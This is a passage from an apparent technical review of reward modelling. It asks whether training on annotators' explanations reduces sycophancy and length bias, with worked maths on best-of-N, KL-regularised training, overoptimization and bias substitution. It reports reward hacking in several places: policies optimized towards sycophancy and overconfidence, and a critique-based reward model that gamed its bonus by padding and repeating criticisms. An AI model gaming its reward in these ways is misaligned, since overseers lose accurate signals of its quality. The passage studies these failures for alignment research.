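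The bias test measured how well a classifier separated toxic posts from normal ones when one or both kinds mentioned a community, such as women or Muslims. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training with annotators' highlights improved the language model BERT's scores on all three versions of the test. When both kinds of post mentioned the community, its score rose from 0.762 to 0.807. An older type of network improved on two versions and got worse on the third, which tested whether it could tell normal posts that mention a community from toxic posts that don't. Its score there fell from 0.662 to 0.636.

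These scores are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If annotators had mislabelled harmless posts in a dialect as offensive, a classifier that copied the mistake would have scored better. The experiment can therefore show that highlights stop a classifier from giving too much weight to words like "Muslim", but not that they correct a prejudice in the labels.

Even the more limited benefit is uncertain. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on the same dataset with a similar method and varied the weight of the explanation loss from 0 to 100. The overlap between the model's attention and the human highlights rose from 0.019 to 0.572, but the bias score for posts mentioning a community stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 at every weight, including zero. Without highlights,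 their BERT scored about 0.05 lower than the one Mathew and colleagues trained, also without highlights. That difference is as large as the improvement Mathew and colleagues attributed to highlights.

In *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022) reduced bias on this dataset by masking the words that name the target communities. This resembles marking the grey squares as irrelevant, because someone already knew which words should not decide the label.

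Classifiers also learn from biased labels, which is a fair point in defense of the analogy. But this doesn't make explanations any more likely to work on sycophancy, because the hate-speech experiments did not test whether explanations can correct a bias that the annotators share.

### Checking the stated reasons

An annotator's stated reason can be useful even if it isn't their real motive. Suppose an annotator likes an answer for its friendly tone but writes, "It correctly explains that brain scans show activity throughout the brain." This misreports the annotator's thinking but is still good training data, because it identifies something that makes the answer better. Invented reasons are harmful mainly when they credit the worse answer with merits it lacks, or mention a minor merit but omit a serious fault.

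Developers can also check an annotator's reasons, which they can't do with a bare preference like "I prefer Response 2". In the Lucifer example, the reason "Response 2 is accurate" would have failed that check.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowdworkers check facts poorly, especially when an answer sounds confident. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers were told to consult Wikipedia or Google and mark any factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

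| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The researchers found errors in about a quarter of the assertive answers, eleven times the rate at which crowdworkers found them. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the differences among their own error rates are uncertain, but the gap between their rates and the crowdworkers' is too large to be explained by sampling error. The persuasive paragraphs that Sharma and colleagues used to defend misconceptions were also assertive, so annotators may well sincerely describe such answers as accurate.

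An overall impression can also affect specific judgments. Hosking and colleagues gave crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers marked these as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question. The researchers suspect they formed a low opinion of the answer and then expected to find errors in it. A reason written after a choice could likewise come from an overall impression.

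Checking an annotator's stated reasons also misses what the annotator leaves out. The comment "Response 2 is warm and gives more detail" may pass every check even if Response 2 argues for a false claim, so someone also has to examine the responses.

### Setting criteria before the choice

Another remedy is to have annotators work through a list of criteria before they choose. This would give them less opportunity to pick reasons that suit a preference they already have. Wu recommends such procedures but did not test them.

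Hosking and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. One group of crowdworkers checked each answer for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes and repetition, and then gave it an overall score. A second group gave only the overall score. The first group's overall scores correlated more strongly with nearly every kind of error.

The researchers conclude that the checklist influenced the scores. But the people who gave these scores had also marked the errors, which could explain part of the difference. Someone with a poor impression of an answer might mark more errors and give it a lower score, which would raise the correlation even if the checklist had no influence. The experiment also didn't test whether the scores became more accurate.

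The dialect experiment by Sap and colleagues is stronger evidence that instructions can change labels, because it compared separate groups on the same tweets. An equivalent for sycophancy would have annotators determine whether the user's claim is true before they read the answers. Nvidia's guidelines already favour answers that challenge a false premise, but annotators can apply that rule only if they recognize that the premise is false. The crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers had a written criterion for factual accuracy, so a criterion may achieve little unless annotators have the means and time to apply it. A criterion also covers only the biases that its author thought of.

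### Critiques from someone else

Hosking and colleagues doubt that asking annotators to justify their scores will fully reveal their biases. A developer could instead ask a different person to write the critique, preferably someone with the time and knowledge to check the facts. The researchers caught many errors that the crowdworkers missed, which suggests that other careful checkers could too. But this is limited evidence for using independent critics, because the researchers were testing their own hypothesis and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They also marked errors without writing critiques or training a reward model on them.

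Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if shared working conditions bias annotators in the same direction, checking whether they agree won't detect the bias. Likewise, a critic who shares the annotator's false belief about the brain won't catch it.

The critic should also not know which answer the annotator chose. Someone asked to explain another person's choice is in much the same position as the participants in Wu's experiment, who sometimes found merits in an answer they had rejected. If the critic is an AI, another reason to hide the choice is that some AI judges gave in to pressure.

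A good independent critique will sometimes contradict the label. For example, the critic may write that Response 2 argues for a false claim when the annotator labeled Response 2 as better. If the developer uses both to train a generative reward model, the developer is training the model to write that an answer is false and then choose it. The model might learn to ignore its own critique.

Replacing the label with the critic's verdict removes the contradiction but makes the explanation's benefit harder to measure, because a reward model trained on the corrected label alone might improve just as much. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train one reward model on the corrected labels alone and another on those labels plus the critiques, then compare how often each gives a higher score to the response that agrees with a false claim.

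## How optimizing against a reward model changes the problem

Comparing scores on a fixed set of answers can show whether critiques made a reward model more accurate on those answers. It can't show what a policy will do with the scores, because the set may contain few of the high-scoring answers that a policy shifts towards. The third objection to the argument for transfer is based on this difference:

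1. Researchers usually judge a classifier on inputs drawn independently of it.
2. Developers use a reward model to find the answers that it scores highest.
3. Overrated answers are more common among those than among answers in general.
4. So explanations could make a reward model more accurate on average without correcting the errors that affect the policy.

Premise 3 is true of any imperfect reward model whose errors affect which answers score highest. An answer can get a very high score because it is very good or because the model overrates it, and selecting for high scores favours both.

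### Selecting the best of N answers

Suppose 1 percent of a policy's answers contain a made-up quotation, which makes them worse than all the others. The reward model scores these answers highest but ranks the rest perfectly. It misjudges a random pair only when exactly one of the two answers has a made-up quotation. This happens about 2 percent of the time, so the reward model's accuracy is about 98 percent. But best-of-N returns an answer with a made-up quotation whenever at least one of the N drafts contains one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 15 percent for 16 drafts, 47 percent for 64 and 92 percent for 256.

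Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for how best-of-N changes the probability of each answer. Let U be the share of the original policy's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. If there are no ties, best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by

N × U^(N−1)

With N = 64, the highest-scoring answer becomes 64 times as likely as before. An answer at the 95th percentile becomes about 2.5 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile about a twelfth as likely. The selected answers therefore come almost entirely from the top tenth. The reward model's accuracy on the other nine tenths barely matters, as long as it keeps those answers out of the top tenth.

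### Training towards the reward

If reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of weight β could find the exact optimum, the resulting policy would be

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability, relative to the others, by e^(1/β). That is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows the direction in which it pushes.

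Let t = 1/β, so that t rises with optimization pressure. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for what is called t here.) In the earlier example, annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correction 60 percent of the time, which gives agreement an advantage of about 0.41 points. Suppose that every agreeing answer has this advantage over every correcting one, and that the original policy agrees with the user's false belief 20 percent of the time.

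1. The original odds of agreement are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.
2. An advantage of 0.41 points multiplies the odds by e^(0.41t), which is about 1.5^t.
3. At t = 1 the odds are 0.375, so the policy agrees about 27 percent of the time.
4. At t = 5 the odds are about 1.9, and it agrees about 65 percent of the time.
5. At t = 10 the odds are about 14.4, and it agrees about 94 percent of the time.

The reward model doesn't change during training, so its accuracy on any fixed test set stays the same. It also fits its labels perfectly. The annotators preferred agreement only slightly, but the trained policy agrees almost every time, because training repeatedly multiplies the odds of agreement by the same small factor. A classifier that gave agreement a 60 percent probability would be well calibrated, and no later step would raise that probability to 94 percent.

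### When training amplifies a behaviour

In real data, rewards vary within each group of answers. Shapira and colleagues derived a general condition for whether training makes a behaviour more common. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 if it doesn't. At the exact optimum,

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over answers from the original policy. Training amplifies the behaviour if answers that show it tend to have a higher e^(r/β), and suppresses it if they tend to have a lower one.

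For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the same change can be written as

a × (1 − a) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here a is the original rate of the behaviour, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among answers that show it, and m₀ is the average among those that don't. The factor a × (1 − a) is close to zero when the original policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour. A policy that almost always gives the true answer will therefore change little under moderate optimization pressure, even if the reward model scores agreement higher.

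The exponential makes the highest rewards matter more than the mean as the pressure grows, so the direction of the effect can reverse. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case in which agreement has the higher mean reward, but a few correcting answers have such high rewards that correction dominates under strong pressure. The case with the two groups swapped is more worrying. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 99 percent of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1 percent score 3. The mean reward is then 1 for correction and 0.03 for agreement. If the policy starts by agreeing 20 percent of the time, agreement falls to about 10 percent at t = 1, then rises to about 51 percent at t = 3 and 98 percent at t = 5. A developer who tested only weak pressure would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

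To test their theory, Shapira and colleagues divided prompts containing a user's false belief into two groups, depending on whether agreeing or correcting answers had the higher mean reward. They then applied best-of-N to a different policy, using the same reward model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the others.

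The test supports the prediction in two ways. The advantage the researchers measured on one model's answers predicted another model's behaviour. The mean also predicted the direction of the change under best-of-N, although best-of-N depends on the highest scores. But the test used one policy and relatively small reward models, and only checked the direction of the change. A version of the same policy after reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original, but the researchers reported that comparison for all prompts together, so it doesn't test the division.

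They also worked out the smallest correction to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief, equal to

β × ln(m₁/m₀)

whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. In the example with a uniform advantage, the penalty is 0.41 points at every level of pressure, and it returns the policy to its original 20 percent. In the example with rare high scores, no penalty is necessary at t = 1, but it has to be about 0.47 at t = 3 and 1.08 at t = 5. A correction that is large enough at one level of pressure may therefore be too small at another. It also depends on software that detects agreement, and a policy may learn to agree in ways that the software misses, for example by presenting the evidence selectively.

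### How far a policy can usefully go

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as optimization against a reward model continues. Because human ratings would have been too expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and then optimized policies against the smaller models.

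The policy's true score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model went on rising. The researchers measured drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average under the new policy of log(π/π₀), the quantity in the drift penalty. For best-of-N it is

ln N − (N − 1)/N

or about 3.2 for 64 drafts. With d as the square root of the drift, the true score closely followed these curves:

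best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a sets the initial gain and b sets how fast it disappears. Under best-of-N, the score peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using at most 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

These labels had none of the biases discussed so far. The judge was perfectly consistent, and its preferences were correct by definition. Optimization still went too far. This supports the claim that the third objection would hold even if every annotator judged perfectly.

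Random noise alone is a poor explanation for the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The expected gain in the true score is then a fixed share of the gain in the reward model's score:

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(noise))

If the true score and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, and the true score does not fall. For it to fall, the errors must behave differently among high-scoring answers, as they do when a policy learns a shortcut.

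Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true score, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement. Penalizing drift had about the same effect as stopping training early, and did not raise the true score the policy could reach at a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

More recent work puts a limit on what additional comparisons can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived and tested the following rule, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift that the developer allows:

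achievable gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

The experiments used a judge with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results, both with best-of-N and with a method that reweights the policy's answers directly. It implies that the allowed drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of drift. If the data limits the gain, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million raises the gain by only about 41 percent.

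The rule applies to data in which each label records only which answer is better. In the mathematical model behind it, learning that one answer is good gives no information about the quality of any other. An explanation such as "brain scans show activity throughout the brain" applies to every answer that repeats the ten-percent myth, including answers nobody has compared. Explanations might therefore allow more useful optimization than the same number of choices without explanations, but the rule neither predicts this nor rules it out.

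### Removing one bias and adding another

Overoptimization concerns an unchanged reward model, but another problem arises when a developer repairs the model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward model can push the policy towards another, because the policy still gains from any other cue the reward model overrates.

They demonstrated this with a length penalty. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model against a recent reward model, deducting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each version four times.

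| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model answered far fewer open questions correctly while claiming to be slightly more certain of its answers. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems and considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy at its original level, so the penalty caused the drop.

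The researchers' explanation is that models often write more when they are unsure because they add qualifications, which a length penalty discourages. Other studies have found that reward models score confident answers higher. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than of how it did so. Confidence rose by only 4 percentage points, while trivia accuracy fell by 15. The researchers did not check whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers caused the change, or whether the penalized policy declined to answer more often. The 95 percent interval for accuracy under the largest penalty was wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, although it lay entirely below the interval without a penalty. The results come from one policy and one reward model.

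### Why a fixed test set can't certify a repair

The same researchers proved that no score calculated on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one. A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding its length, confidence and quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. Users care only about quality. A developer repairs the reward model by removing length from the sum.

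A policy can't easily change length alone. As long as the reward pays for length, training also increases whatever usually accompanies length in that policy's answers, and the repair removes this side effect. If the features are normally distributed, the repair changes the trained policy's average of any other feature by

−(correlation of that feature with length) / β

The table shows four policies that differ only in these correlations, with β = 1. The reward model, the repair and the test set are the same in every row.

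| Confidence–length correlation | Quality–length correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a new bias |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every test-set score is therefore the same in all four cases, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer. This is because the outcome depends on correlations in the policy's answers, which the test set doesn't contain.

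The theorem assumes that the test answers come from some source other than the original policy, as they usually do in public benchmarks. If they do come from that policy, a developer who knows β can weight each answer by e^(r/β) to estimate the effect of training. The estimate is poor when the trained policy favours answers that the original one rarely produced. It is more dependable to optimize a policy against the reward model before and after the repair and measure its answers directly. The researchers proved that this distinguishes the four outcomes if the developer measures true quality and all the relevant biases, but unmeasured biases can still grow.

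Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but it has the same effect on the trained policy as halving β. In the earlier example, doubling the rewards at t = 1 would raise the agreement rate from 27 to 36 percent. Repairs often change the scale, so a policy may behave differently afterwards for reasons unrelated to the bias.

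### Published length corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. One fits a curve that predicts reward from length and subtracts the prediction from each score. The other, from Fein and colleagues, deletes a length direction. For each prompt, the reward model chose among 64 answers from a small language model.

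On general instructions, subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. This correlation pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. One reward model went from mildly favoring longer answers (0.088) to more strongly favoring shorter ones (−0.228). On mathematics problems, the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096, and the accuracy of the answers that one reward model selected fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

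Subtracting the curve improved the selected answers to general instructions for two reward models, worsened them for two and made no clear difference for the fifth. None of these effects exceeded two percentage points in head-to-head comparisons. Deleting the length direction worked better, bringing the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models and improving the selected answers for four. For the other model, answers selected with the correction won only 46.2 percent of comparisons against those selected without it. Length corrections can therefore work under optimization, but the pooled correlation is a poor predictor of which ones will.

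The researchers then reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. Twelve reported that the optimized policy had improved, but did not measure enough other biases to rule out that one bias had replaced another. None of the 30 reported all the evidence the researchers consider necessary to certify a successful repair.

### Length and sycophancy together

Length and sycophancy may be linked, so a repair for one could affect the other. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts. In every case, Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. This may be because telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than reassuring them. A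 length penalty could therefore unintentionally favour endorsement.

The evidence for this is only correlational. When the researchers used each model's separate verdict on who was at fault, they found no reliable link with length. In their experiment, penalizing length also didn't significantly change how often the policy abandoned an answer after a user questioned it, although the original policy already did so very often. The direction of the link probably depends on the task. In the misconception test by Sharma and colleagues, for example, the agreeable paragraphs were longer than the curt corrections. A developer who trains on explanations about padding should therefore also measure sycophancy, without assuming it will rise.

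### Classifiers under pressure

A defender of the analogy can object that people optimize against many classifiers too. Spammers rewrite their messages until they pass the filter. Loan applicants learn which habits raise a credit score. Researchers who study adversarial attacks search for small changes to an input that make a classifier fail, often using the classifier's gradients.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this problem mathematically. A designer announces a classifier, and the people being classified can then change their features at a cost. Suppose a loan approval is worth $100 to an applicant, and raising their credit score by one point without becoming more reliable costs $5. Anyone less than 20 points below the threshold then has a reason to raise their score. A lender who expects this can set a higher threshold.

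Reward training has nearly the same structure. An applicant changes a feature if the benefit exceeds the cost, and a policy shifts towards an answer if the gain in reward exceeds β times the drift. Bias substitution had also already been seen in classifiers. Earlier studies found that suppressing one shortcut in an image classifier can make it rely more on another, and some of the digit classifiers that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez trained with successive penalties eventually relied on the grey squares again.

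The objection is right that optimization pressure isn't unique to reward models. This defeats the broad version of premise 1, which treats independent inputs as normal for classifiers. But most of the evidence that explanations help comes from classifiers that weren't under such pressure. In the main test that did apply pressure, the fact-checking attack, training on human highlights made the loss of accuracy larger. The remaining contrast is between the conditions in which researchers tested explanations and those in which developers use reward models.

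The amount of feedback also differs. A spammer may learn only whether a message got through, while a policy in training receives a numerical score for every answer it writes. An attacker with access to a classifier's gradients has just as much information, so a reward model is most comparable to a classifier under a strong attack.

Reward models are in one respect easier to protect than spam filters, whose designers can't control the spammers. A reward model's developer controls the optimization and can stop it, increase the drift penalty, or collect new comparisons of the answers that the policy has begun to write.

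### Partial repairs

If explanations remove only part of a bias, the benefit depends on how strongly the policy is then optimized against the reward model. In the example with a uniform advantage, the policy's agreement rate depends only on the advantage multiplied by t, so halving the advantage has the same effect as halving the optimization pressure. The table shows the agreement rate for a policy that starts at 20 percent.

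| Reward advantage of agreement | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (no repair) | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 0.20 (half removed) | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 0 (all removed) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| −0.10 (correction slightly preferred) | 18% | 13% | 8% |

Removing half of the advantage clearly helps at any fixed pressure, but at t = 20 the policy would again agree 94 percent of the time. If a repair instead makes the reward model score correction even slightly higher than agreement, more pressure reduces sycophancy. At high pressure, the sign of the remaining advantage therefore matters more than its size.

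Ranking accuracy can hide this progress. When the advantage falls from 0.41 to 0.20, the reward model still ranks every agreeing answer above every correcting one, so ranking accuracy stays at zero. A change from 0.01 to −0.01 would raise accuracy from zero to 100% but barely affect the policy at these levels of pressure.

Real reward models give different answers different advantages, and a few overrated answers can dominate the results even after the average advantage has changed sign. A fair test of explanation supervision would therefore compare reward models trained with and without explanations at several values of N or β. It would measure the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the answers that each model selects or trains a policy to produce. Results from policies trained with critique-based reward models are more direct evidence than ranking accuracy alone.

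## Reward models trained on critiques: methods and results

Three studies from 2026 trained generative reward models to give good reasons as well as correct verdicts, and then trained policies against them. On average, these policies outperformed policies trained against reward models that learned from verdicts alone. None of the studies tested for sycophancy, and they measured length only indirectly.

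### Right verdicts with flawed reasons

A guess between two verdicts is right half the time, but a guess at a mathematics problem is rarely right because there are so many possible answers. Wang and colleagues found that when language models solved competition mathematics problems correctly, their working was almost always valid. When models picked the better answer in comparisons from HelpSteer3, the Nvidia collection with written justifications, the critique was still flawed in 26.1 percent of cases for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a reward model trained on verdicts alone.

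Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call this spurious correctness. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer sympathizes and gives advice in a bulleted list, while the other explains the biology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly preferred the first answer, but its reason was that bullet points are easy to scan.

Lucky guesses are one source of spurious correctness. Suppose a reward model either finds the decisive reason or guesses. Lucky guesses are then as common as unlucky ones, and the unlucky ones are its only errors. If its accuracy is a, the share of correct verdicts with flawed reasons is

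(1 − a) / a

or one third at 75 percent accuracy. Lai and colleagues tested RRM-32B, a reward model with 32 billion parameters, which was right on 74.7 percent of the HelpSteer3 comparisons. The formula gives 34 percent for this accuracy, but the measured share was 59.0 percent. Something other than luck must have led the model to many of its correct verdicts. It may have been a shortcut such as formatting, or a legitimate reason that the reference critique left out.

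These rates also depend on the reference that critiques are compared with. Lai and colleagues report 12.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, less than half the rate that Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues compared the model's critiques with the human ones. Lai and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, summarize the human reviews and grade the critiques against those summaries. Gemini 3 Pro's own rate of 5.6 percent, the lowest in the study, therefore comes from grading its own critiques against its own summaries.

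Human critiques seem to contain information that an AI judge can't easily supply. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 model-written critiques as correct or incorrect by hand. GPT-5 mini's judgments matched only 49.0 percent of these labels when it assessed the critiques directly, but 85.7 percent when it compared their main arguments with those in a human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73.5 to 91.8 percent. Although the sample is small, these differences are large.

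### Critiques as extra input

An earlier method gave critiques to a scalar reward model as additional text to read. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, used three steps:

1. For 5,000 human comparisons, a language model wrote a short critique of each answer separately, without seeing which one the annotator had preferred.
2. The researchers attached each critique to its answer and trained the reward model on the combined text, using a version of the Bradley–Terry loss.
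3. For each test comparison, the same language model wrote new critiques, and the reward model scored the answers with these attached.

An AI wrote all the critiques, so the reward model learned nothing about the annotators' own reasons. It also needs a critic every time it scores an answer.

The most relevant test is a set of trick questions on which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on this set for all three starting models, from 64.3 to 70.0 percent for the smallest and from 73.9 to 82.5 percent for the strongest. The strongest model had already been trained on a lot of preference data, and the critiques made it less accurate on other tests. On general instructions, its accuracy fell from 63.4 to 51.3 percent.

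Poor critiques, written by a small Llama 2 model, lowered the smallest reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions from 54.5 to 43.1 percent. Critiques also helped less as the number of comparisons grew. Those by Command R+, a mid-range critic, helped a great deal with 5,000 comparisons but made little difference with 200,000. Ye and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these reward models.

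### A bonus for matching human critiques

RM-NLHF, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses human critiques to train a generative reward model. For each comparison, the model writes eight critiques, each followed by a verdict. GPT-5 mini then lists the main arguments in each critique and in the human one, and counts the matches. An argument matches only if it makes the same point about the same answer. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, only that error counts.

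Precision is the share of the model's arguments that match, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the model found. The similarity score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the human critique has two main arguments and the model's has three. If two of them match, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If only one matches, F1 is 0.4. The reward for the attempt is then:

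- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right and F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5

λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the size of the bonus. Training makes attempts with an above-average reward more likely. When all eight verdicts are right, a reward for the verdict alone treats the attempts as equally good, while the bonus favours those with better reasons.

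People wrote critiques for only 36,255 of the 164,062 training comparisons. For the rest, a second model, trained on the examples with human critiques, predicted the bonus. Wang and colleagues kept updating this second model because its predictions otherwise became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed. In an early experiment, they gave the bonus only where a human critique existed, and the result was worse than with no bonus.

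The final 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.4 percent across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 percent for an otherwise identical model trained without the bonus. (The paper gives its overall score as 64.8 percent, but the seven scores average 63.4.) The difference was much larger in one test under optimization pressure. The researchers had each reward model choose the best of N answers from a small language model, with these results:

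| Percentage correct | One answer | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, verdict-only reward model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| Programming, RM-NLHF | 77.1 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| Mathematics, verdict-only reward model | 62.9 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| Mathematics, RM-NLHF | 62.9 | 64.9 | 66.8 | 67.6 |

Having more answers to choose from led to slightly worse programs with the verdict-only reward model, but better ones with RM-NLHF. Choosing among eight answers is still only mild pressure, and both tasks have answers that a computer can check, so the result may not extend to open-ended questions.

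Wang and colleagues also trained a policy against each reward model for 100 steps. Four AI judges compared the two policies' answers. On average, they preferred the RM-NLHF policy's answers 52.3 percent of the time and the other policy's 39.4 percent, and the rest were ties. The margin ranged from about 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge to under 6 with either Kimi K2.5 or Qwen3-Max.

### How the bonus was gamed

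Training with the bonus also optimizes against an imperfect score. At first, Wang and colleagues measured similarity by recall alone, and the reward model learned to write very many criticisms, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark scores. If a human critique makes two arguments and the model lists 20 that include both, recall is a perfect 1. Precision is only 0.1, so if similarity were measured by F1, the score would be 0.18 and the model would get no bonus.

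The reward model still gamed its bonus after the switch to F1. In longer training runs, it began to repeat the same criticism, and its outputs became extremely long. Its bonus kept rising while its verdicts got worse. The researchers fixed this by having GPT-5 mini check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

So the measure of critique quality had developed something like a length bias, because adding text raised the score without adding better reasons. Both tricks were easy for the researchers to spot. Critiques that consistently give plausible but unimportant reasons would be harder to notice.

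With the bonus, the reward model's critiques had a wider vocabulary and used words such as "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive", "clear" and "detailed" less often. "Comprehensive" and "detailed" are natural ways to praise a long answer, so this change may mean the model relied less on length. But word counts don't show whether its verdicts changed in the same way.

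### Credit only when both the verdict and the reasons pass

R-Align, the method of Lai and colleagues, has a stricter rule than RM-NLHF, which gives a reward of 1 to a right verdict even if the critique is flawed. R-Align gives the reward model 1 only if its verdict is right and its critique contains the decisive reasons in the reference, and 0 otherwise. During training, the open model GPT-OSS-120B checks whether the critique contains those reasons.

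Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the reference reasons. For HelpSteer3, it combined the reviews of several human annotators and was instructed to treat their findings as true. For the other datasets, it had only the label and was instructed to explain why the preferred answer was better. If it found no material difference, it was to justify the label by tone, brevity or formatting.

Gemini may therefore generate an argument for a bad choice, as some of the AI judges did in Wu's experiments. If an annotator preferred a false but agreeable answer, R-Align would train the reward model to repeat Gemini's argument for it.

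The table shows results for a reward model built from Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. The last column gives the average score of a policy on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming, instruction following and conversation, after training against this reward model. The policy averaged 53.9 before this training.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Flawed reasons, HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Flawed reasons, RewardBench 2 | Policy average |
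|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 29.0% | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% | 14.6% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made the model slightly more accurate, but it also increased the share of correct verdicts that had flawed reasons. R-Align improved accuracy and reduced this share. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, verdict-only training barely changed the share, and R-Align again reduced it.

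The policies trained with R-Align scored about two points higher on average than those trained with verdict-only reward models. With the smaller reward model, the R-Align policy did better on conversation and difficult mathematics but worse on a test of precise instruction following, where it scored 26.9, compared with 30.3 for the verdict-only policy and 32.0 for the original policy.

### The collapse under RRM-32B

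Lai and colleagues first compared two existing reward models, RRM-32B and the original Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. When they trained the same policy against each model, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's scores on independent tests kept improving under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B.

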